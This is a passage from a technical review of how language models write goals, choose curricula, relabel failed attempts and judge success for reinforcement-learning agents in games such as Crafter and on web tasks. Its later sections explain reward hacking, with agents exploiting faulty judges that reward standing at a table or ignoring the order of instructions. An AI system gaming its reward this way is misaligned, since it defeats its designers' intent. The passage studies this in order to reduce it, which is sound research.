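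- As relabeller, it reads the latest attempt and lists up to ten things the agent achieved, with the step at which each happened. This is hindsight relabelling, so an attempt that failed at its intended goal can still teach the agent something.
- As judge, it checks the intended goal, the subgoals and the relabeller's list.

For the first 4,000 episodes, the agent practises only goals from the relabeller. The generator starts after that, when there are known goals for it to combine.

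For each goal, the agent learns by storing the shortest sequence of actions that reached it and replaying that sequence later. This works because the kitchen starts in the same state every time, but it would fail in a different kitchen.

In 10,000 episodes, LMA3 collected about 9,000 distinct goal descriptions, although some described the same behaviour in different words. As an outside check, the researchers wrote exact tests for 69 goals, such as slicing a yellow potato. Applying these tests to the agent's stored sequences, they found successful ones for 98% of the goals. A version without the goal generator also reached 98%, so the relabeller seems to account for most of this result, at least for simple goals. The generator increased the variety of goals only slightly, and putting more elaborate examples in the relabeller's prompt had a much larger effect.

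Colas and colleagues also measured the judge's errors by labelling 100 attempts by hand. The judge missed 9% of the successes and accepted 9% of the failures. At these rates, a larger share of rewards is false on hard tasks than on easy ones. If an agent succeeds in 100 of 1,000 attempts, the judge would reward 91 successes and 81 failures, so nearly half of the rewards would be false. If the agent succeeds in 900, only about 1% of the rewards would be false.

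### Why success rates are not enough

An agent learns little from tasks it always fails, because it never earns a reward, or from tasks it always completes, because its behavior already works. A simple rule is therefore to choose tasks that the agent completes about half the time.

This rule fails for tasks that depend on luck. Suppose a key is hidden at random in one of two identical chests and the agent can open only one. It will succeed about half the time however long it practises. Learning progress, the recent change in the success rate, is a better guide because it stays near zero for this task and is higher for tasks where the agent is improving.

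Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, estimate learning progress by testing the policy on every task at regular intervals. They first correct each success rate for luck:

t_norm = (t_eval − t_random) / (1 − t_random)

where t_eval is the policy's success rate and t_random is that of an agent acting at random. If random play succeeds 20% of the time and the policy 60%, the corrected rate is 0.5.

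The program keeps two running averages. The recent average moves a tenth of the way towards each new corrected rate, and the gradual average moves a tenth of the way towards the recent one, so it lags behind. Learning progress is the gap between them after a reweighting:

LP = |f(p_recent) − f(p_gradual)|, with f(p) = 0.9p / (0.8p + 0.1)

The function f enlarges differences between low success rates and shrinks differences between high ones. The formula ignores the sign of the change, so a task also gets priority when the agent is forgetting how to do it.

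To turn these values into probabilities, the program subtracts their mean, divides by their standard deviation, applies the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and scales the results to add up to 1. The table shows this calculation for three tasks with invented success rates.

| Task | Gradual | Recent | Learning progress | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect three pieces of wood | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.015 | 23% |
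| Make a wooden pickaxe | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.292 | 55% |
| Mine a diamond | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22% |

The first two tasks have both improved by 10 percentage points, but the pickaxe's learning progress is about 20 times as high because its success rate is low. The diamond still gets about a fifth of the practice, since σ never reduces a task's weight to zero.

### Leaving out dull tasks

Choosing tasks by learning progress can also waste practice on endless variations of the same task. An agent that can collect two pieces of wood will make progress on collecting three, then four. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave a language model a list of the tasks the agent does well and asked it which of the others a person would find interesting. The program multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001. If the model marked the wood task in the table as boring, the pickaxe would get 72% of the practice and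 the diamond 28%.

The researchers tested this in a version of Crafter without the survival tasks. They mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 numerical variations and 1,023 dummy tasks that the agent always failed. They counted a task as learned when the agent's success rate reached 20%.

| How the program chose tasks | Learned, of the 105 possible tasks | Learned, of the 15 interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|
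| At random | 4 | 3 |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| Learning progress and GPT-3's filter | 82 | 14 |

The filter helped even with the variations it marked for the agent to ignore, presumably because the skills overlap. The filter did about as well as one based on the researchers' own labels. But the test was fairly easy for GPT-3, because the examples in its prompt already marked repeats of a mastered task as boring. In further tests, the filter helped when the boring tasks were synonyms or combinations of the interesting ones.

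*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compared language models' choices with people's in a simple controlled experiment and found that they differ. The gains in Crafter still hold, since the filter there only had to recognise variations, but the result is a reason to doubt that a model would pick the tasks a designer finds interesting in a larger game.

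Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 invent tasks for an agent in AI2-THOR, a simulated 3D kitchen, and write the conditions for success as code. The agent learned 13 tasks, compared with 2 when the program added random tasks and chose among them by learning progress. Many of the random tasks were too hard, so much of this gain probably came from GPT-4 proposing feasible ones. Each agent was also tested only on tasks from its own training, so the scores don't come from a common test.

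Code that reads the simulator's state avoids the errors of a video judge, but the conditions it checks can still differ from the instructed task. In one example, GPT-4 suggested slicing a potato with a knife. Its code required the agent to see the potato, see the knife and then have a sliced potato, but not to hold the knife.

A follow-up, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), has the model write the code for the environment too. The model sees only a few earlier tasks when it invents a new one, because the full archive would not fit in its input. A second check then compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive to determine whether it is interestingly different.

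### Predicting progress on thousands of goals

OMNI's regular tests become impractical when there are many goals. With 25,000 goals, testing each one once takes 25,000 episodes and gives a single pass or fail for each. A program could instead record results only for goals the agent practises, but it would miss improvements that carry over to other goals.

*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) trains a predictor to fill these gaps. A language model turns the text of a goal and its starting scene into a list of numbers, and a small network uses them to predict the probability of success, C(g). Both are trained on the outcomes of recent episodes. Since similar goals get similar numbers, a success at growing one plant also raises the predicted chance of growing others.

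The program saves earlier versions of the predictor and estimates learning progress as

ALP(g) = |C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|

MAGELLAN then selects goals in proportion to their ALP, except for a share that it picks at random, which falls from 100% to 20% during training. With the success rates in the table above, the wood and pickaxe tasks would each have an ALP of 0.10 and the diamond task 0. Once the random share reaches 20%, their chances of selection would be about 47%, 47% and 7%. MAGELLAN has no reweighting, so it does not favour the pickaxe task over the wood task.

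Gaven and colleagues tested MAGELLAN in Little-Zoo, a text game in which the agent picks up objects and grows plants and animals. Of the 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible because the scene lacked something they required, and only 0.1% involved growing a carnivore, the hardest kind. Among the methods that didn't use human-made goal groups, only MAGELLAN reached 90% success in every category after 500,000 episodes.

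A method with human-made groups of goals learned faster, but it had a large advantage because one group contained all the impossible goals. MAGELLAN has to identify these itself. Even at the end of training, it picks 20% of its goals at random, and 80% of those are impossible, so about 16% of episodes go to impossible goals.

MAGELLAN's predicted success rates for unseen goals were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for a method that tracks each goal separately and assumes a success rate of zero for new ones. Its error was larger, at 0.30, for goals involving carnivores. When the researchers replaced all the goals during training, MAGELLAN adapted well if the agent was already making progress on a related kind of goal. If the agent was making no progress on any goal, MAGELLAN had nothing to generalise from and had to search at random like the other methods.

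### Looking beyond recent progress

Even a perfect estimate of recent progress doesn't account for how practice on one task helps with others, and it can't be used to rank tasks on which the agent has never succeeded. In *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel use a language model to address both problems. Before training, the model receives descriptions of the tasks and the learner and produces two graphs.

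The first graph estimates how much learning one task helps with another, on a scale from 0 to 1. The program uses it to calculate a task's downstream potential, D, by adding up the benefits for all unsolved tasks within a few links. It multiplies the strengths along each path and discounts each link by a factor κ. With κ = 0.9, a single link of strength 0.8 counts as 0.72, and two such links in a row count as 0.52. The priority of a task is then

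S = LP × (w + αD)

where w is the task's own importance, α sets the weight of the downstream benefits, and the program first puts w and D on a common scale. A wooden pickaxe can therefore outrank a task with the same recent progress that leads nowhere.

The second graph lists what the agent should be able to do before direct practice on a task is likely to help. For getting a diamond, this would include making an iron pickaxe. The program can then distinguish a task that has just come within reach from one that is still too hard, even though the agent has failed every attempt at both.

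The researchers tested the method on 256 text goals in Craftax. It helped most when they were training the agent to do one particular task, and it produced substantial gains on some targets where learning progress alone achieved little or nothing. Across all the goals, the gains were modest for an agent that could use only basic actions. They were larger, and lasted to the end of training, for an agent that could also use previously learned skills, each as a single step.

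*Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) suggests measuring progress as the change in an agent's success rate after it has had time to adapt. An agent that adapts within a few attempts may fail at first and then succeed, so testing only its first attempt would understate what it can do. The paper leaves experiments with this measure to future work.

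## Handling goals that do not fit the game

A curriculum can steer practice away from goals the agent makes no progress on, but the agent usually has to fail at them first. Other methods try to keep such goals out of practice from the start, or to make use of the failed attempts. Which method helps depends on why the goal doesn't fit the game.

### Kinds of mismatch and their cost

The table sorts the mismatches by whether the agent can ever get past them, with examples from a game like Crafter.

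| Mismatch | Example | Can the agent reach the goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing object | Sharpen the axe on a whetstone, in a game without whetstones | Never |
| Unavailable action | Pick up the table, which stays where the player puts it | Never |
| Missing prerequisite | Collect stone, with no earlier step for the wooden pickaxe | Only if it discovers the missing step |
| Wrong order | Make a stone pickaxe, then collect stone | Only if it does the later step early |
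| Wrong moment | Eat a cow, after eating the only one nearby | Later, if it finds another |

Missing prerequisites are a particular risk in Crafter because, as Qi and colleagues point out, its 22 achievements depend on one another in chains up to eight levels deep.

A goal that is achievable at the start of an episode can also become impossible later in it. Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024), in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, built a small game in which a character needs a sword and a shield to defeat a monster and can never drop either item. Once the character has the sword, it cannot reach any situation without the sword for the rest of the episode.

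How much harm an impossible goal does depends on how the training method assigns goals. It only takes up a place when the agent gets a list of goals, as in ELLM, but it wastes the whole episode when the agent gets one goal at a time. It does the most harm when the agent must finish each goal before receiving the next, because it blocks every goal after it.

Suppose each goal has a 10% chance of being impossible, independently of the others. A list of six separate goals still contains 5.4 usable ones on average. But if the six goals are steps in a plan that the agent must complete in order, it can finish only 53% of such plans (0.9⁶), and only 35% of plans with ten steps.

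Goals in the wrong order cause problems only when the agent must follow them in a fixed sequence. The agent can then get past a wrongly ordered step only by doing something its current goal does not mention, which is also how it has to find a missing prerequisite. Story Shaping's triples are unordered, so they would avoid this problem entirely.

### Do language models notice that an object is missing?

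The simplest remedy would be for the writer model to detect that a goal does not fit the game and decline to write it. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh et al., 2025) tested whether 12 language models do this, using 2,574 prompts based on two household simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. Each prompt contains a task and a list of the objects in the scene, and the model has to turn the task into formal goals, such as the book being on the shelf.

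The researchers altered ordinary prompts in four ways. They mentioned an absent object in passing, removed an object that the task required, replaced object names with synonyms, or swapped the scene for an unrelated one. The last change makes the task impossible, so the right answer is an empty plan or a refusal.

The table shows VirtualHome results for five of the larger models. The first two columns give the share of objects in the models' answers that were absent from the scene. The last column covers unrelated scenes only. Of the answers that named no absent object, it gives the share that were empty plans or refusals.

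| Model | Absent objects, ordinary prompt | Absent objects, unrelated scene | Empty plan or refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 6% | 74% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2% | 14% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5% | 36% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.5% | 38% | 19% |
| Mistral Large | 2% | 47% | 17% |

The paper highlights that the altered prompts raised the rate of invented objects by up to 40 times, a ratio that is so large partly because ordinary prompts rarely produce them. The absolute rates are more useful, and for most of the models they are high enough to matter in training.

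The last column matters as much, because a model can avoid inventing objects and still write a bad goal. One model, asked to turn on a washing machine in a bathroom that had none, turned on the shower. Another correctly noted that there was no cat to pick up, but then set the goal of picking up some clothes. Such a substitute is worse than an impossible goal in one respect, because the agent can reach it and earn reward.

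Synonyms caused a milder problem. For a scene with a "pail", a model wrote a goal about a "bucket". The agent could achieve this goal, but a judge that matches exact names would never reward it.

Feedback helped only partly. Llama 3 8B named 66% of the missing objects when the scene was unrelated to the task. This fell to 59% after a general message that the answer did not match the scene, and to 25% after a message that listed the objects it had invented. For a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the figures were 71%, 55% and 42%. A program that can list the invented objects could also delete the goals that mention them, which would take less computation and be more reliable.

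These rates come from household tasks and models from 2024 and 2025, so they are weak evidence about how a current model would do when writing goals for a game. The gap between Gemini 2.0 Flash and the rest suggests that the weakness is not inherent in language models. But newer models and those trained to reason at length are not always better. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than 2.0 Flash, and small models trained to reason at length sometimes produced reasoning that identified an object as missing from the list, then concluded that it must be there because the task required it.

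### Choosing from a list of valid goals

If the writer model can't reliably reject bad goals, the program can limit what it is allowed to write. *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning* describes a thorough version for Crafter:

1. Before training, a language model reads the paper that introduced Crafter and part of the game's source code. It extracts a list of subgoals, each with what must be true beforehand and what changes afterwards.
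2. A program links the subgoals into a graph. Some need every prerequisite (a wooden sword needs wood and a table), and others need any one of several (either a wooden or a stone sword is enough for fighting a zombie).
3. During play, one language model proposes several plans from this graph, based on a description of what the agent observes.
4. A second model looks up the conditions for every subgoal in the plans, ranks the plans and suggests corrections. A third combines the best parts if the top plan needs changes.
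5. A tracker gives the agent extra reward for completing subgoals in the current plan.

SuperIgor's prerequisite graph contains only its writer model's prior assumptions about the game. This graph draws on the game's code, so it should contain few nonexistent objects or unavailable actions. The checking step is separate because a model that reviews its own plan tends to repeat its mistakes.

The conditions also help with timing, but only if the program or a model checks them against the agent's current situation. Without that check, the agent could still get the goal "make an iron pickaxe" in the first minute.

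A looser option is to fix the form of the goal. The planner in *CrafterDojo* can only output goals to mine, craft or place an item. This rules out actions the agent's controller does not support, though the format alone would still allow impossible goals such as mining a sword.

Any list of allowed goals takes away some of what the language model was supposed to provide. Writing one requires the game's code or good documentation, which commercial games rarely offer. The agent never practises goals that nobody listed, such as building a wall around its shelter. A list can also be too strict. If the graph requires a sword for fighting zombies but a character could win bare-handed, the check will reject a good goal.

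### Estimating whether the agent can reach a goal

A program can also learn from experience which goals are reachable. Zhao and colleagues did this for planning agents that choose a target from future situations generated by a neural network. These targets are game states instead of sentences, but the network makes similar mistakes. In the sword-and-shield game, some targets could never exist, such as a character walled in by lava, and others were possible in the game but the character could no longer reach them.

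The researchers added a second network, the evaluator, that estimates how many steps the agent needs to get from its current state s to a target g. It learns from the rule

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g)

where s′ is the next state. D(s′, g) is 0 if s′ satisfies the target, and infinite if the episode ends there without satisfying it. For a reachable target, the estimates settle at the true distance. For an unreachable one, no state ever supplies the 0, so each update pushes the estimate higher.

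The evaluator gives a probability for each possible distance to a target. In the experiments, it sorted distances into 16 slots, with the last covering everything from 16 steps to never reaching the target. Suppose it gives a 20% chance that a target takes at most 8 steps, a 30% chance that it takes 9 to 15, and a 50% chance that it takes 16 or more or is never reached. If the agent has 8 steps to reach the target, its chance of success is 20%. An agent can reject targets with very low chances and then request another target or explore at random.

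The choice of training data is the hard part. Agents of this kind usually learn about targets by hindsight relabelling, which uses states that the agent did reach. An evaluator trained only on these would never see an impossible target, so it could easily rate one as close by. Zhao and colleagues therefore mixed three sources:

- Half of the targets came from the same episode as the starting state, which teaches short distances well.
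- A quarter came from other episodes of the same task. If one attempt took the sword first and another took the shield first, a state with only the sword can be paired with a target with only the shield. The evaluator then learns that there is no way from one to the other.
- A quarter came from the network that imagines targets, including its impossible ones.

The evaluator reduced the number of impossible targets that the agents pursued, and the agents did better on new levels. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) gives fuller results from 20 training runs of each version. About 3% of one agent's imagined targets were permanently impossible, and about 5% were temporarily impossible. Even these small shares matter, because an agent that looks for the shortest route tends to choose shortcuts that don't exist.

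A second agent, LEAP, plans a whole chain of targets, so one impossible target makes the whole plan fail. It failed so often on the standard 12 by 12 levels that the results were hard to interpret, and Zhao had to use 8 by 8 levels instead. These failures are consistent with the arithmetic for long plans above.

The method would need changes before it could filter written goals. Zhao's program can check exactly whether the agent has reached a target, but a judge has to decide whether it has met a written goal. If the judge never recognises a success, the evaluator will learn to treat the goal as impossible. Sixteen slots are also far too few for a game in which getting a diamond may take hundreds of steps.

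A deeper problem is that the estimate describes what the current policy can reach, so early in training a diamond looks as impossible as a whetstone. Rejecting every goal with a low estimate would stop the agent from learning anything hard. Giving rejected goals a small share of the practice would avoid this, but it would waste some episodes.

### Relabelling a failed attempt

Hindsight relabelling starts from the failed attempt and looks for a goal that it did satisfy. LMA3 used this in a text kitchen. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models*, applied it to Craftax-Classic, the fast copy of Crafter. Their method, OIR, works as follows:

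1. The agent receives an instruction from a store of ten and plays.
2. A program turns the attempt into text, with the agent's observation and action at each step.
3. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, reads the text and lists instructions that the agent completed. The prompt forbids instructions about moving or exploring, presumably because almost any attempt would satisfy them.
4. The program pairs the attempt with each new instruction and recalculates the reward. A step counts as success if its description has a cosine similarity above 0.9 to the instruction.
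5. The new instructions replace older ones in the store. Those that the agent completes some of the time get priority.

The prompt includes a short example attempt in which the agent walks to a tree, chops it, places a table, makes a wooden pickaxe, sleeps and wakes up. If its original instruction was to make a stone pickaxe, the attempt would have failed and earned nothing. The accompanying table shows four of the new instructions from the example answer.

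| New instruction | Did the agent do it? |
|---|---|
| Collect wood from a tree | Yes |
| Place a crafting table | Yes |
| Make a wooden pickaxe | Yes |
| Prepare all the tools to collect stone, then make a stone pickaxe | No, it never collected stone |

The first three turn the failed attempt into three successful examples. The last is an invented achievement, and it comes from the example answer in the prompt. If the program accepted the relabeller's output without checking it, the agent would learn that chopping a tree and sleeping is a way to make a stone pickaxe.

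OIR's similarity check prevents some false rewards. Suppose the step that made the wooden pickaxe has a similarity of 0.8 to the invented instruction. The agent gets no reward for that step if the threshold is 0.9, but it gets a false positive reward if the threshold is 0.7. In the experiments, low thresholds sped up early learning but hindered later learning, which the researchers attribute to rewards for partly finished tasks.

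The check compares an instruction with only one step at a time, so a true description of several steps, such as collecting wood and then placing a table, may not resemble any single step closely enough to earn a reward. The invented instruction can also enter the store without earning a reward, and the agent will then practise it. That does little harm here, since a stone pickaxe is a sensible thing to make, but the agent would waste every attempt to make a whetstone, which the game does not have.

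Over three runs of ten million steps without any game reward, OIR completed an average of 33.1% of attempts across the game's 22 standard instructions. An agent that practised those 22 instructions with exact rewards from the game completed 18.2%. The biggest differences were on tasks that need several steps:

| Instruction | OIR | Exact rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Place a table | 96% | 30% |
| Defeat a zombie | 88% | 3% |
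| Make a wooden pickaxe | 77% | 2% |

The agent with perfect rewards did worse because it had to practise all 22 instructions from the start, including diamonds, and learned nothing from most of its attempts. OIR's instructions came from things the agent had just done, so they were achievable. The comparison is good evidence that well-chosen goals can outweigh some errors in the rewards. It does not show that relabelling beats a good curriculum, because the agent with perfect rewards had no curriculum.

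OIR also did worse than the exact-reward agent at waking up, which the exact-reward agent did successfully in 91% of attempts. This is probably because OIR stores only ten instructions and soon loses the rare ones. A more fundamental limit is that relabelling can only describe things that have already happened, so truthful relabelling can't teach an agent to mine iron if it never finds any.

### Asking a second model to check

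A second judge is a natural defence against invented achievements. Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, tested one on language-model agents that use websites and software tools. These tasks are not games, but the failed attempts have the same form. The method has four stages:

1. A program or language model classifies each failure and discards attempts with serious faults, such as made-up observations.
2. A language model extracts the facts that the attempt established.
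3. GPT-4o mini writes a new task that the attempt would satisfy and gives its confidence. If this is high enough, a different model, Qwen2.5-72B, checks the new task against the full record. Both must reach the threshold, and GPT-4o mini has up to three tries.
4. A program turns the accepted pairs into training data.

Ding applied this to 3,000 failed web attempts and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the result. Human annotators checked a sample of the accepted pairs.

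| Training data | Invalid new tasks | Success on 200 new web tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts only | – | 17.8% |
| With relabelled failures, one judge | 5.9% | 25.7% |
| With relabelled failures, same model used twice | 4.4% | 26.0% |
| With relabelled failures, two different models | 2.9% | 26.5% |
| Two different models, no confidence threshold | 15.0% | 22.3% |

Relabelling with one judge produced 7.9 of the 8.7 points gained, and the second judge added only 0.8. Without the confidence threshold, about half of the gain disappeared. The error rates of 5.9% and 2.9% mean about 10 bad pairs out of 169 and 4 out of 137, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Checking with a different model is still cheap, since the whole process cost $2.98, but it throws away good data. Annotators found that 39% of the pairs the filter rejected were valid.

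The published procedure also has a gap. With a threshold of 0.5, a new task that GPT-4o mini scores between 0.4 and 0.5 never reaches the second model. If no other attempt passes, the program accepts the task anyway.

One of Ding's examples shows how two judges can agree on a doubtful label. An agent using GitLab, a site for software projects, had to list a user's open issues that nobody had updated for 30 days. It found 11 open issues, filtered for those with recent updates, got 8, and reported that none were stale. By these numbers, the other three were stale, and the agent had filtered for the wrong issues. The new task was to list all the open issues with their labels and dates. Both judges accepted it with high confidence, although the agent's final summary mentioned only eight of the 11.

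### Time limits and permission to skip

A time limit restricts how many steps an agent can waste on a bad goal that gets past every check. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* describes a Craftax design in which the policy can temporarily pursue a goal it has already learned, such as collecting wood, on the way to its assigned one. After 32 steps, it returns to the assigned goal regardless of what has happened. A badly timed choice therefore wastes less than 1% of a full episode.

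Choosing the step limit is difficult. If collecting iron takes 100 steps, a limit of 60 makes the goal impossible. A limit of 32 steps can work in the Craftax design because the agent only calls on goals it has some success with, and it can call on them again. For a new goal, a designer could start with a generous limit and shorten it after seeing how long the agent usually takes.

CrafterDojo's planner chooses a new subgoal whether the last one succeeded or failed, so a bad subgoal doesn't end the attempt. An agent following a fixed plan can't get past a bad subgoal unless it can skip a step.

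SuperIgor's agent can use its DONE action to skip useless and impossible steps in a plan, but this doesn't help when a step is missing. Volovikova and colleagues also note that the extra action makes exploration harder. In a game with 17 other actions, an agent that chooses at random will pick DONE about once every 18 actions and get through a six-step plan in about 108 actions, usually before it has done much of what the plan describes.

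### Goals that are reachable but unwanted

Suppose a player wants to keep a cow alive as food for later, and the writer model generates the goal of eating it now. Eating a cow is on any list of valid goals for Crafter, and the evaluator would give it a high chance of success. If the agent eats the cow, which takes only a few steps, a relabeller would label the action correctly and a second judge would confirm the label. None of the remedies would catch the problem, because they all compare the goal with the game or with the agent's behaviour, not with what the player wanted. ELLM's senseless goals earned so much reward for the same reason.

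Relabelling can even add unwanted goals to the training data. In another of Ding's examples, the agent had to find a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou with a vegan menu that was open late on Sundays. It found none with a star, and the new task was only to find the best-rated Italian restaurant with a vegan menu. The new label is accurate, but it drops the conditions that made the request difficult. In a game, "reach the village without hurting anyone" could become "reach the village" in the same way, and an agent trained on many such labels would get a lot of practice at ignoring the condition. Ding reduces this risk by also including each attempt in the training data as a bad example for its original task.

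Some unwanted goals only waste time. In a maze in *STO-RL* (2026), a language model's route to the exit included an area that the agent could reach but that was a dead end. Such detours may not matter much if the agent still earns its main reward for the final result. In *SCOPE* (2025), an agent for a text crafting game learned from a language model's subgoals, many of which were hard to understand. Replacing them with clear subgoals designed by hand raised the agent's success rate by only 2%.

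Checking the final result can protect against unwanted goals only as far as someone has defined that result. CrafText's strict check would fail an agent that ate a cow on the way to collecting wood, because eating a cow is an achievement the instruction did not request. The check would not detect that an agent had cut down trees the player wanted to keep.

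## How wrong rewards mislead the agent, and how to reduce them

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts at a task and succeeds in 1% of them. The judge accepts 90% of the successes and 5% of the failures, so it rewards 9 successes and about 50 failures. Only 15% of the rewards are deserved. If p is the success rate, a is the share of successes that the judge accepts and b is the share of failures that it accepts, the deserved share is

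pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

When the agent rarely succeeds (p is small), the share of rewards that are deserved depends far more on how often the judge accepts failures (b) than on how often it accepts successes (a). If the judge accepted every success, that share would rise only to 17%. If it accepted 1% of failures instead of 5%, the share would rise to 48%.

### Why training makes it worse

Training moves the agent's behaviour towards whatever earns reward. Suppose the task is to make a wooden pickaxe, and the judge wrongly accepts any attempt that ends with the agent standing at a table. At first 5% of failures end this way, but they earn most of the agent's rewards, so it learns to stand at a table. Once it does so in half of its attempts, the judge gives about 500 false rewards per thousand attempts, and the share of rewards that are deserved falls below 2%. The judge hasn't changed, but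 its error rate on this agent's attempts is ten times higher.

Random errors do much less harm than errors that some behaviour triggers reliably. If the judge accepted 90% of successes and, by chance, 5% of failures, the average reward for an attempt would be 0.05 + 0.85 × (the chance of success). More success would still mean more reward, so the errors would slow learning without pulling the agent towards any particular wrong behaviour.

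Such behaviour is an example of reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way the designer did not intend. The problem is older than language-model judges. In 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described a game agent that put collecting reward ahead of other measures of success.

### Similarity rewards in three games

ELLM's similarity rewards worked well in a modified version of Crafter. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested rewards of this kind on longer and harder tasks. Experts wrote the instructions in advance, so the experiments are about errors in the judge rather than in a model that writes instructions.

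- In Crafter, a fixed list of instructions leads to a diamond.
- In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari platform game with keys, ladders and deadly falls, 97 instructions guide the agent through the rooms.
- In a MiniGrid task with nine small rooms, the agent must touch at least three objects in the right order, and the game pays only at the end.

Huang and colleagues used two judges from earlier work. Pixl2R compares the instruction with the latest frame, while ELLM-, a variant of ELLM, compares it with what changed over a stretch of play. Both rely on CLIP, a model that produces embeddings for both pictures and sentences. The researchers trained CLIP further on expert play from each game.

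The judge rewards the agent at every step where the similarity is high enough. When the rewards for one instruction total 2, the judge moves on to the next. An agent that stays somewhere with a similarity of 0.5 could therefore collect the full reward in four steps without carrying out the instruction.

The table compares these agents with PPO, the standard learning algorithm, and with DEIR, a novelty-seeking method. The score combines the success rates for all the instructions the same way the Crafter score does.

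| Agent | Montezuma's Revenge | MiniGrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Pixl2R and DEIR | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| ELLM- and DEIR | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |

The similarity rewards did worse than novelty-seeking in all three games, and clearly worse than PPO with no added reward in MiniGrid and Crafter. Adding them to DEIR cut its MiniGrid score by almost half or more. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a map of the rewards showed that the agent received them across large areas, including for falling off cliffs.

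False positives explain only part of these gaps. In Crafter, the fixed instructions also limited the agent because they did not cover what to do when a zombie attacks. In MiniGrid, the judge also missed many real successes, probably because the game's abstract shapes look nothing like the photographs CLIP learned from.

The judges had scored much better in tests before training. In Crafter, about 98% of the rewards that ELLM- gave on test examples were correct, although another score in the same table implies a figure nearer 76%. Even a judge that scores 98% can give mostly wrong rewards when the agent rarely succeeds. If half of the test examples were successes, only about 33% of that judge's rewards would be correct once the agent succeeded in just 1% of its attempts.

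### What cosine similarity misses

One fault of cosine similarity is that sentences with similar wording get similar embeddings even when they describe different outcomes. Huang and colleagues give the example of "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill", which differ by only one word.

The other fault is that when an instruction has several parts, the similarity can be high even if the agent has done only one part, or has done them in the wrong order. Suppose, for simplicity, that the embedding of "pick up the tool, then fix the machine" is the sum of two vectors of equal length at right angles, one for each part. The cosine similarity between one part and the sum is 1/√2, or about 0.71, so an agent that only picks up the tool would pass a threshold of 0.5. Since a sum is the same in either order, doing both parts in the wrong order would score 1. Real embeddings keep some information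 about order, but often too little.

The researchers tested for these faults by spoiling matching pairs of instructions and play. They reversed the video, added "do not" to the instruction, swapped the order of two parts, or cut one part out. The judges still gave many spoiled pairs high scores, even though their training had included similar pairs as examples of mismatches.

### False rewards against missing ones

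Huang and colleagues compared the two kinds of error by replacing the learned judge with a program given the correct subgoals. One version left out the reward for a set percentage of subgoals. The other rewarded every subgoal but also gave a one-off reward of 0.1 at wrong places covering the same percentage of the map. The false rewards reduced the final score more than the missing rewards did.

This comparison supports the direction of the effect but not its size. A map has many more places than there are subgoals, so equal percentages do not mean equal amounts of error.

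A second experiment used simulated judges in three rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*. Most of the agents also received a novelty reward from random network distillation, the method DLLM uses to reduce the value of familiar goals. The last column shows how much reward the agent earned over all of training, so it is higher for agents that learn sooner.

| Added rewards | Success | Reward over training |
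|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – |
| Perfect judge | 100% | 0.287 |
| Novelty | 100% | 0.550 |
| Novelty and perfect judge | 100% | 0.608 |
| Novelty and a judge that also pays near each target | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| Novelty and a judge that ignores order | 16.7% | 0.051 |

The judge that ignored the order of the instructions did the most damage. Its agent kept pursuing the last instruction, "walk left to the door", without first getting the key that opens it. Carrying out every instruction would still have earned the most reward, but the agent settled for the reward that was easy to get, and the novelty reward was not enough to change that.

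Huang and colleagues treat the agent with only a novelty reward as the extreme case of missing rewards, because it never received a reward from a judge. It succeeded every time, while both agents with false rewards did worse. Missing rewards did little harm here because the novelty reward was enough to solve the task. Without the novelty reward, adding a perfect judge raised PPO's success rate from 0% to 100%.

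The agent rewarded only by the perfect judge followed the experts' longer route and learned more slowly than the agent rewarded only for novelty, which found a shortcut by jumping straight to a rope.

### The argument for cautious rewards

The paper also gives a mathematical argument, which starts with why correct rewards for subtasks help. Without them, learning resembles a random walk through possible policies, and the time a random walk needs to cover a distance D grows with D². If expert instructions split the distance into four equal parts, the total time is proportional to 4 × (D/4)², a quarter of the original. This assumes the instructions lie on a fairly direct route to a good policy.

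In this argument, the judge's reward is an estimate, h(s), of the reward still to come from state s. If the goal pays 1 and is d steps away, the true value under the best play is V*(s) = γᵈ. With γ = 0.99, a state 100 steps from the goal is worth 0.37. If the goal would be only 50 steps away with the key, and the judge wrongly counts the key as collected, the estimate is 0.61, which is too high.

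An earlier theorem splits the gap between the agent's play and the best play into two parts. One depends on how well the learning algorithm maximises the altered reward. The other depends on the estimates, and its upper limit is a constant times the sum of two terms:

- how far h falls short of the true value along the best path
- how far h exceeds the best value available under the altered reward, along the agent's own path.

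If the estimates are pessimistic, the second term cannot be positive, and the first term is limited because an estimate cannot fall below zero. But estimates that are too high can make the second term grow, because the agent seeks out places with high estimates and so encounters more overestimates.

The exact condition for a pessimistic estimate is

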